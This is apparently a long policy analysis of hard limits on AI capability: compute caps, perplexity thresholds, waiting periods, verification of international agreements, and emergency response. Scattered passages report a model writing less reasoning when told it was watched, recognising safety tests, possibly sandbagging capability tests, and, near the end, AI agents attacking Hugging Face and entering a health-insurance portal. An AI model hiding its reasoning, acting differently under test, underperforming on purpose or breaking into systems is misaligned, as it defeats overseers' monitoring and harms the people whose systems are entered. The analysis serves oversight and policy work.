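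## How could a hard limit on AI capability be set, and how long would it hold?

A government can cap AI capability only indirectly, by limiting something it can measure. It could limit the inputs to a model, above all the computing power used to train it. It could limit results by forbidding any model that scores above a threshold on an agreed test. Or it could regulate development, for example by making companies wait before they use a new model to help build its successor.

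Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes thresholds and a waiting period of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable but wants a law that slows development. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he is open to limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He prefers blocking models whose safeguards haven't kept up, because that rewards companies for building safer technology. A compute cap doesn't offer that reward, since it stops careful and careless developers alike.

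### Compute caps and how they erode

Under a compute cap, a regulator calculates the FLOP in each training run from the developer's report, the number of chips and how many days they ran. A fixed cap allows more capable models over time because training methods keep improving.

To work out how long such a cap lasts, let F be the FLOP in today's largest runs, C the cap, and g the factor by which algorithmic efficiency (the capability that a given amount of training compute yields) grows each year. After t years, a run of C FLOP achieves what would take C × g^t FLOP with today's methods. It matches today's frontier when C × g^t = F, so

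t = ln(F/C) / ln(g)

If F is 5 × 10^26, the rough figure for GPT-6 Astra, and C is 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, the frontier is 500 times the cap. If efficiency triples every year, developers who obey the cap reach today's frontier in ln(500)/ln(3), or about 5.7, years. The table gives the number of years for other caps and rates.

| Efficiency growth per year | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^23 FLOP |
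|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.6 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 16-fold | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Making the cap ten times stricter gains about two years if efficiency triples annually, but only seven months if it grows sixtyfold.

MIRI uses the threefold estimate, and a rough calculation from two other sources gives nearly the same rate. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the recent growth of effective training compute, which counts better methods as well as more FLOP, at about tenfold a year. The speaker in *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* guesses that software drove about half of total AI progress over five years. Because gains multiply, half of a tenfold gain is the square root of ten, or about 3.2. This is weak support, since the one-half figure is a guess and covers prompting and data as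 well as training algorithms.

The higher rates in the table are assumptions, but AI that helps with AI research could make them realistic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If algorithmic efficiency also improved twice as fast, threefold growth a year would become ninefold, and a cap of 10^24 would last 2.8 years instead of 5.7. For AI that could do all AI research by itself, Forethought considers initial speed-ups of between 2 and 32 times. At 32 times the threefold pace, the cap would last about two months.

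Methods are also unlikely to stop improving before they make up a factor of 500. Forethought estimates that efficiency could still grow by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI automates the research, and 500 is less than three factors of ten. Forethought acknowledges that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork, but even the low end would have to be more than a thousand times too high for improvement to run out before it defeated the cap.

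All these figures assume that research continues as it does now, and a halt might slow it. Finding better algorithms can take expensive experiments, which the *takeoff speeds* talk lists as a possible bottleneck. Under a cap, companies would have less reason to pay for them, and some researchers would leave the field. If efficiency grew by only 50% a year, the cap would last 15 years. But better methods would also become the only legal way to build a stronger model, so the remaining effort would concentrate on them. Developers wouldn't need huge experiments for this, because a method only has to work at the scale the cap allows. And if today's strongest models kept running, they could help with the research. MIRI's ban on efficiency research is meant to keep g low, and how long its cap lasts depends on that ban at least as much as on the 10^24 limit.

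A capped run that matches Astra isn't necessarily a disaster, since Astra already exists. Nobody knows how much more training compute than Astra's would make models intolerably dangerous. If the threshold is 100 times Astra's compute, 100 × F replaces F in the formula, and the cap holds 4.2 years longer at threefold annual growth or 1.1 years longer at sixtyfold.

A regulator could also lower the cap as methods improve. But if efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP after ten years, which a single H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could perform in about 12 hours.

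A limit on training FLOP also misses the capability a model gains from computing power used when it runs. Modern models work through hard problems in a long written chain of thought, so a developer that had used up its training allowance could let the model reason for longer instead. A cap on the number of chips a company uses would limit some of this, but it would also restrict ordinary service to customers.

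### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

A limit on results doesn't erode in this way, because it applies to the finished model, however little computing power went into it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed such limits on 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared.

In the statement, OpenAI calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These would apply even to perfectly aligned AI, because something vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

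Only the limits relative to people are strictly hard limits, since good safeguards alone wouldn't let a developer exceed them. The thresholds are closer to checkpoints. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei's September essay contained a similar idea, that a developer whose model reached a defined level would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further.

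OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still tell what a model is doing and why. One way to check is to read the model's chain of thought, but 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading. Requiring a developer to find a better method before crossing the threshold is sensible, and would also create a commercial reason to work on the problem.

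Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company exceeded it. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, adds that the proposal gives governments no specific role. OpenAI would have the companies agree on standards among themselves, whereas Amodei wants a law.

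### What perplexity measures

OpenAI thinks perplexity, used alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for the thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for this on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how surprised it is, on average, by the token that does come next. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ to the second, and so on,

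log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. The product of the four is 0.0625, or one-sixteenth. The average of the logarithms, with the sign reversed, is 0.69, and the perplexity is 2. The model did as well as if it had faced two equally likely options at every step. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

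Pachocki argues that unexpected new abilities come from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and that later refinement mostly draws them out. He published OpenAI's scores on the text it currently uses to track progress. The table adds the ordinary perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
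|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of chains of thought |
| A recent model he doesn't name | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

He writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He therefore wants a limit on the score itself, since a company can't test for an ability it hasn't thought of. He proposes that developers commit to common limits and keep to them until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. For the range from 0.68 to 0.70, which looks like an obvious place for the first limit, he asks only that companies agree on how to evaluate models in that range before they first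 use them.

Pachocki fears a sudden jump in capability. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when an upgrade to the model at 0.76 produced a stream of solutions. He thinks the same could happen to research on pre-training as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. A compute cap would work badly in that case, because g would rise abruptly. A perplexity limit would still apply, and developers could tell when a model was approaching it, since they can measure perplexity during training and stop the run.

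### The trouble with a perplexity limit

Pachocki concedes that laboratories would struggle to compare scores, because they use different test texts and train on different data. Microsoft's AI chief has also objected that the scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Mint's *Explained* notes that a fair comparison also needs the same tokenization, the way software cuts text into tokens. Suppose the surprises in a passage add up to 700. If one company's software cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.70. If another company's model predicts the passage exactly as well, but its software cuts it into 900 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.78. That difference of 0.08 is as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, and a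 shared test text would remove the problem of different test texts.

Outsiders can't check the published scores because, as Diario TI points out, OpenAI measured them on its own internal code. An independent body could keep a secret text and run every company's model on it, but it would need access to closely guarded models.

A cap would also give companies a reason to do badly on the test. They now try to lower perplexity, so a good score is hard to fake. Under a cap, a company could remove text resembling the official test text from its training data. The resulting model would predict the test text poorly but be just as capable at the things customers pay for. OpenAI's earlier models show a harmless version of this mismatch. Pachocki says skill at predicting code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on.

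The most important gap in a perplexity limit is that it misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, which has made models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. A company could stop at the permitted score and keep improving the model through post-training and longer thinking. A perplexity limit would therefore weaken over time, as a compute cap does, but because of a different kind of progress. Combining the two limits would leave fewer ways around them, but the perplexity score still wouldn't reflect better reasoning.

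Nobody knows the lowest possible score, either. It is above zero because some text is unpredictable. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.40, the same fall would remove less than a quarter. Pachocki expects scores to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, and each small improvement to bring a larger increase in intelligence. If so, evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger increases in intelligence.

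Finally, perplexity can't express the limit Altman and Brockman want, which is on how far AI exceeds people. People's capability doesn't come from guessing the next token, so a human score would be a strange baseline. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers also object that low perplexity doesn't prove a model is accurate. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and the comparison with people would have to come from those.

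### Tests run out

Those other evaluations have been becoming obsolete quickly. In January 2025, Karnofsky wrote in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that it had become difficult to create a durable benchmark, since AI systems kept matching people on new tests much sooner than expected. A test on which the best models get nearly everything right can show that they have passed a certain level but not how far beyond it they are.

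METR's time horizon is a measure of AI capability that in principle has no maximum. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. But someone has to write the tasks and find out how long people take to do them. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a law set the limit at 40 hours, those tasks couldn't reliably show whether a model had crossed it. Longer tasks would help, but each takes longer to prepare, and a regulator would have to finish the new set before models passed the range that the old one could measure.

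Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Astra did so in safety tests around half the time, according to 80,000 Hours. When a model behaves well in a test it recognises, testers can't be sure it would behave the same way elsewhere. A capability limit raises the further worry that a model might deliberately do badly. Perplexity has an advantage here because it comes straight from the probabilities a model assigns in pre-training, before anyone has trained it to act as an assistant.

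Companies might also game official tests. The blogger thezvi doubts that required audits and risk reports would constrain companies, and notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with a California law and another that it treats as the real one. Despite its flaws, perplexity is appealing partly because a single number measured by an outside body would be harder to game than a long report.

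### Is there a quantity to cap?

Some critics think the idea of a hard capability limit is confused because it treats intelligence as a quantity. OpenAI describes perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ", but Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that even human IQ doesn't measure an amount of anything. He cites the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that instances of a true quantity can be both ordered and added, so that a larger amount consists of smaller ones. Length meets this test, but IQ has never been shown to. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to a reference group, so someone with a score of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with 70.

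Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which. The steps on the scale represent unequal differences in hardness. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. OpenAI's scores seem to be similar, if smaller improvements near the floor bring larger leaps.

The usual reply goes back to Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and concluded that the tests had something in common. Pachocki similarly argues that one number describes many abilities fairly well, because they improved together as perplexity fell.

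Brock's objection is strong against limiting how much smarter than people AI may become, because such a limit needs a scale on which distances are meaningful. It is weaker against forbidding models above a certain score, which only requires that those models be generally more dangerous than models below it. Similarly, legislators limit drivers' blood alcohol without assuming that bad driving is a single quantity.

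A general ceiling works only if abilities keep rising together, and the ceiling itself might stop that. The pattern Pachocki describes comes from years in which one company tried to improve its models at everything. A company facing a general limit would have good reason to specialise, and could build a model that stays under the limit overall but is far better than any person at hacking. Regulators would therefore also need separate limits on the most dangerous skills, and would have to identify those skills in advance, which the use of perplexity was meant to avoid.

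### Waiting periods

A waiting period regulates how developers use a model after its training. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reprints passages in which Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies use AI to write code that filters data, as they have for years. At the other is full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous. He would set the limit through a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

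Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, alongside a delay to its next training run. Safety and security work is exempt, and Amodei calls the company's steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The exemption makes sense because waiting is meant to give people time to study the new model and strengthen their defences, and the model may be the best tool for both. But safety and capability research overlap. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful for research. Anthropic itself decides whether a project counts as safety or capability research.

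The wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can carry on with older models. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the previous one did, a wait of w days delays the work by w × (1 − 1/s) days. A 14-day wait therefore delays it by a little over one day if the new model speeds research up by a tenth, by seven days if it doubles the speed, and by almost 13 days if it makes research ten times as fast.

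Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, considers the 14-day wait grossly inadequate. He supposes that six generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic loses control, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits would then delay the loss of control by 84 days. He says this estimate is generous because six generations may be far too many.

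The real gain would be even smaller if work on older models continued. The table again uses the simple case in which each generation doubles the speed of research and the intervals run 12, 6, 3 months and so on. It shows the time until the sixth generation is ready, including the nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project suggested.

| Waiting period | Months until the sixth generation |
|---|---|
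| None | 23.6 |
| 14 days | 24.8 |
| 60 days | 28 |
| 90 days | 30 |
| 9 months | 38 |

In this example, Anthropic's rule gains about five weeks and Amodei's proposed law four to six months. The acceleration continues after the wait. With a 90-day wait, the seventh and eighth generations arrive within six weeks of the sixth, because researchers may still use the older models, which are by then extremely fast. A fixed wait therefore only delays a runaway process. To do more, the agency would have to lengthen the wait as the intervals between generations shrank.

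A waiting period would not stop progress from other sources. Companies could still buy more chips and run larger training runs, and human researchers could still have good ideas. Deciding when the wait starts would also require measuring capabilities, because the proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could release a series of small improvements and argue that none was significant. If the company sold a new model to customers during the wait, rival developers might use it in their own research, so the rule would have to apply to those rivals too.

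Amodei is reluctant to adopt a delay of 60 or 90 days alone for commercial reasons. According to Parekh, he notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose much of its lead. Häggström finds this reluctance morally unacceptable because he thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any delay it can get. How much of its lead a company could lose by waiting alone is an argument for a law that binds all the companies at once.

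Such a law would give the agency a great deal of power. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei's proposal, reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that he has no plan for restraining the regulators. But if the agency had no discretion, the wait would end on a fixed day regardless of what the evaluators had found, and the company could then use the model to develop its successor.

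## How would anyone know that a rival had stopped?

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. If the United States and China agreed to halt frontier training, each would want to know where the other's AI chips are, what those chips are computing and what the other's researchers are working on.

Chips are the easiest to check because they are expensive, they come from a handful of factories, and running a large number of them takes a big building and a lot of electricity. It is harder to check what the chips are computing. Little of that is visible from outside the building, and the code, data and model weights that would settle the question are what companies and governments most want to keep secret. Research is even harder to check because much of it needs very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis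 of two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic improvements behind them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

### Where detection breaks down

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, including MIRI's draft treaty. The researchers start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be supervised. Inspectors must then stop supervised chips from doing forbidden work, make sure that newly made chips go to supervised sites, and find existing chips outside those sites.

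Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could handle supervised chips and new chips even under a very strict limit. If inspectors can't tell what a supervised data centre is doing, they can cut its power. If they lose track of new chips, governments can halt production at the few suppliers, which include only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Hidden chips would be harder to find under such a limit, because a smaller facility looks more like an ordinary building and there are more buildings to confuse it with. The eight proposals nevertheless concentrate on controlling supervised chips.

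The breaking point of a measure is the size below which it stops working, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate it in H100-equivalents at a single site. A facility with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, so satellite images usually reveal it. Software written by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the same kind of cooling units as hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container.

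Electricity records are similarly limited, because small data centres are hard to identify from their power use. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit every one. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to run 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary American businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

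How much this matters depends on the agreement. Four of the eight proposals set a limit on training compute: 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft, 10^25 in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre. The table shows how long a site of each size would take to reach these limits if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Can outsiders spot it? | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
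|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, and hiding it is difficult | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly, unless the owner hides it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Rarely | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | No | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

An agreement with a limit of 10^27 FLOP could rely largely on satellites and electricity records, because a site small enough to escape notice would need decades to exceed the limit. Those sources would not be enough to enforce MIRI's lower limit, because a site with 1,000 chips would exceed it in a month. Inspectors would have to know about the chips before they were delivered to the site.

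The breaking points are rough estimates. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Counting the chips

The most direct way to find chips is to know who bought them. Under a registry, owners would declare their chips, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the records of the companies that made and sold them. If owners declared fewer chips than the records showed, inspectors would know that some were missing, but not where they had gone. Most companies could accept disclosing how many chips they have and where they are, but an army might not.

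Epoch AI, a research group, has attempted such a count from public information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities for only 15 per cent. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If governments could locate more than 99.9 per cent, as Krueger claims, about 20,000 would be missing. Governments have tax files, customs records and subpoenas, which Epoch lacks, but to reach Krueger's figure they would need to find 98 of every 100 chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay missing.

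Someone might also spread a training run over many small sites, each too small to need registering. MIRI's draft treaty forbids this, but it would have been hard to catch under the original rules. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarises a simulation of such networks, which extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. In response to the results, MIRI added a rule that owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. By its estimate, secretly training a frontier-scale model would then cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites, or tens of thousands in total.

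Technicians would have to visit all those sites, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that the operation could stay secret. That is plausible for a frontier-scale run. But a run just large enough to break the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP might need only about a hundred sites with 16 chips each, and therefore far fewer people.

### Checking what known chips compute

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can guard its doors, install cameras and monitor its power use and network traffic. These checks show whether the chips are busy, and perhaps roughly what kind of work they are doing. Inspectors generally need more detail to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

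*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The three technical layers are security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each complete layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so a state that defeated one would still have to get past the rest.

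Features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the two governments would have to trust whoever made the chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya recommends giving up on such features as a near-term goal. He writes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips.

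He proposes recomputation instead, which means running a sample of the declared work again to see whether the results match. The data centre would stay in the owner's hands, and the process would go roughly like this:

1. Devices on the network cables record the traffic in and out of each group of AI servers. They send the other government only hashes, short codes that anyone can recalculate from the original data but that don't reveal it.
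2. The owner keeps the data and a log of the work that each part belongs to.
3. At any later time, the other government picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The owner puts the data into a sealed computing room on its own premises.
4. Computers that each side trusts check the data against the hashes, run the declared work again and compare the results. If everything matches and the work is permitted, nothing else leaves the room.

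If inspectors recheck a fraction p of all jobs at random, a cheat who runs k forbidden jobs escapes detection with probability (1 − p)^k. With p at 1 per cent, a cheat escapes detection 99 times in 100 after running one forbidden job, but only about 5 times in 100 after running 300. A long training project produces a lot of traffic, so even sparse checks could catch it, provided that the devices record everything.

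A software fault or a cosmic ray could cause a mismatch even if nobody had cheated. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement with false alarms, but if governments excused them all, cheats could blame the equipment. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how they would investigate, but leaves the details open.

He aims for a system that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors. Nobody has shown that this works in a large data centre. The engineering firm Amodo is building a recomputation pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A startup called Lucid Computing runs a separate testbed, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes both its successes and its failures. Amodo has a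 stake in this technology because it develops it, but even its own account describes only pilots.

### Whistleblowers and researchers

People can reveal projects that no satellite or registry would uncover. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects. He suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission offers them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also promise asylum to informants and their families.

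The same arithmetic applies to people as to computing jobs. If each of 500 people on a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them stay silent is less than 1 per cent. With 20 people, it is 82 per cent. Whistleblowers are therefore a better safeguard against a large secret national programme than against a small research group. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is too optimistic if a government picks loyal staff and watches them closely.

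For laboratories that do declare themselves, Scher proposes resident auditors, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear plant since 1978. Software could also screen a laboratory's code for forbidden experiments and show inspectors only what looks suspicious. His most useful suggestion is that inspectors review the code of every large training run on monitored clusters. A secret group might discover a better method with a few chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit it, and inspectors would then notice the unfamiliar method.

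Research restrictions would probably deter most people even without this monitoring, because few researchers want to go to prison. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. He also worries about automation. A secret project that needs human experts has to recruit them, and any of them could reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research, such a project needs mainly chips, so undiscovered data centres become an even larger gap in the monitoring. All this monitoring could also be used for political repression, though a whistleblower hotline carries much less of that risk than software that records what researchers do on their computers.

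### Inspectors inside the laboratory

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 5 August 2026) proposes a much simpler method, called whole-lab inspection. The United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. Inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but couldn't change anything. AI companies already log most of this, so Choussat and Khoja, both at the Center for AI Safety, think giving inspectors access would be fairly easy. AI agents could search the records and flag anything a person should examine.

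Whole-lab inspection could verify compliance with rules that a chip count can't check. Inspectors could see whether a company was letting AI systems conduct research on their own, or which abilities it was trying to improve in post-training. They could also confirm that a company had converted a data centre to run only finished models.

Its main drawback is that it exposes nearly every trade secret. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets already leak, because employees change jobs and discuss breakthroughs openly at work, and because foreign states can bribe insiders or break into networks. This seems true of ordinary research ideas, but theft takes time and may fail, whereas an inspector would get complete and current information. Other specialists want to close these leaks. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed that the US government agree on security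 guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility.

Rival governments have accepted each other's inspectors before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left (Uppsala University, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But these inspectors could find missiles at the gate without studying how the factory built them. Whole-lab inspectors would have to examine the research itself, and much of their evidence would come from the company's own records. A government could hide a forbidden project by leaving it out of those records or putting it in a building the inspectors didn't know about.

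Choussat and Khoja would look for such buildings with chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data, so their proposal could fail in the same ways as the other proposals. It would work best for a slowdown that allows fairly large training runs, because a hidden site would then have to be large too.

### Breakout time

Inspectors have to discover cheating early enough for other governments to respond within the breakout time, which is how long a cheater needs to reach the forbidden capability, but they don't have to make cheating impossible.

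Before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, American officials estimated that the country could produce enough material for a bomb within two to three months. The deal removed about two-thirds of Iran's installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, which lengthened that time to about a year. Iran kept a nuclear industry, but other governments would have had months to react if it had expelled the inspectors.

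An AI agreement could do the same with chips. Suppose that the forbidden capability takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train, ten times the rough figure for GPT-6 Astra, and that a country has two million H100s in monitored data centres. At 40 per cent of peak speed, each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. If the country expelled the inspectors and used every chip, it would need

5 × 10^27 / (2,000,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 6.25 million seconds, or 72 days.

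If the rival had first dismantled four-fifths of its chips, the remaining 400,000 would take 362 days. Another 100,000 chips that inspectors had never found would cut this to about nine and a half months, so hidden chips would weaken such an agreement but not ruin it.

The year is useful only if other governments notice the breach and agree on a response before it runs out. It is also much less certain than the figure for uranium, because nobody knows how many FLOP the forbidden capability takes. If the estimate could be three times too high, governments would have to aim for a breakout time of three years to be sure of having one. Better training methods would also shorten the breakout time. If they improved threefold each year, the 400,000 chips would need only four months by the following year. Unlike enriched uranium, a stronger model may also speed up the work that remains, by helping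 with the research that leads to the next model. An agreement that stops development further below the danger line would therefore gain more time than the distance alone suggests.

### What could start within months

Choussat and Khoja claim that verifying a slowdown requires no new technology, while most of the technical literature lists unsolved problems. They differ mainly because Choussat and Khoja would let rivals see each other's secrets, which the other researchers are trying to avoid. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features and attached devices until research makes substantial progress. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree about whether rival states could ever rely on verification hardware. The optimists expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the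 most pessimistic consider it totally impossible. IFP wants the US government to help set up a verification consortium, shared testbeds and one fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that much remains to be built.

Methods that depend on people and records are much closer to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates intelligence gathering from people, including whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible in less than a year. The timings in the table assume both governments cooperate wherever a method requires it.

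| Method | What it could detect | When it could start | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Now | Few |
| Chip registry | Missing chips | Within months, with gaps | Number and location of chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret projects, especially those with many staff | Within months | Whatever the source knows |
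| Whole-lab inspection | Forbidden work at known companies | Within months | Nearly everything |
| Recomputation | Undeclared work in known data centres | After successful pilots | Few, if it works as designed |
| Features built into chips | Undeclared work on those chips | After several years | Few, if the chips are secure |

Choussat and Khoja are probably right that two willing governments could start verifying a slowdown at known companies within months. A strict halt would be harder to verify, because nobody has shown how to find small hidden clusters.

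*Nuclear Arms Control Verification (2023)*, a study of what AI can learn from nuclear treaties, recommends building an incomplete verification system early and giving it the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. For AI, that could mean starting the chip registry now, since every month of unrecorded sales adds chips that inspectors would later have to find.

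## What can governments do in the first hours and weeks of an AI emergency?

Inspectors enforcing a treaty would work over months, but governments may have only days or hours to respond once an AI system is breaking into other people's computers or has copied itself to machines its developer doesn't control. They would have to rely on the laws, contacts and plans they already had.

A response has five steps. Someone has to notice the problem (detection) and tell the people who can act (notification). Investigators have to work out which system caused it and whether a person was directing that system (attribution). Engineers have to stop that system from doing more damage (containment). Someone has to decide whether to restrict the model or shut it down. The order varies, since a company under attack will usually disconnect its servers long before it knows who attacked it.

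| Step | Who can act today | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer, from its logs, or the victim, from the damage | Nobody is watching the right logs |
| Notification | The developer or the victim | The law may not require it, or may name the wrong recipient |
| Attribution | The developer, hired investigators and intelligence agencies | The developer holds the best evidence |
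| Containment | The developer, cloud companies and victims | Copies may be running elsewhere |
| Restriction or shutdown | The developer, the European Commission and the US government | The legal powers are slow or uncertain |

Until the decision to restrict a model, governments depend heavily on private companies, and above all on the developer.

### How long the 2026 incidents took

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. So OpenAI, which had the best records of what the agents did, took nine days from the start of the attack to identify them, including four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

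The other case took much longer. An OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. An agent trying to do harm could have done a great deal in that time, and the people responsible for the portal would not have known to look for it.

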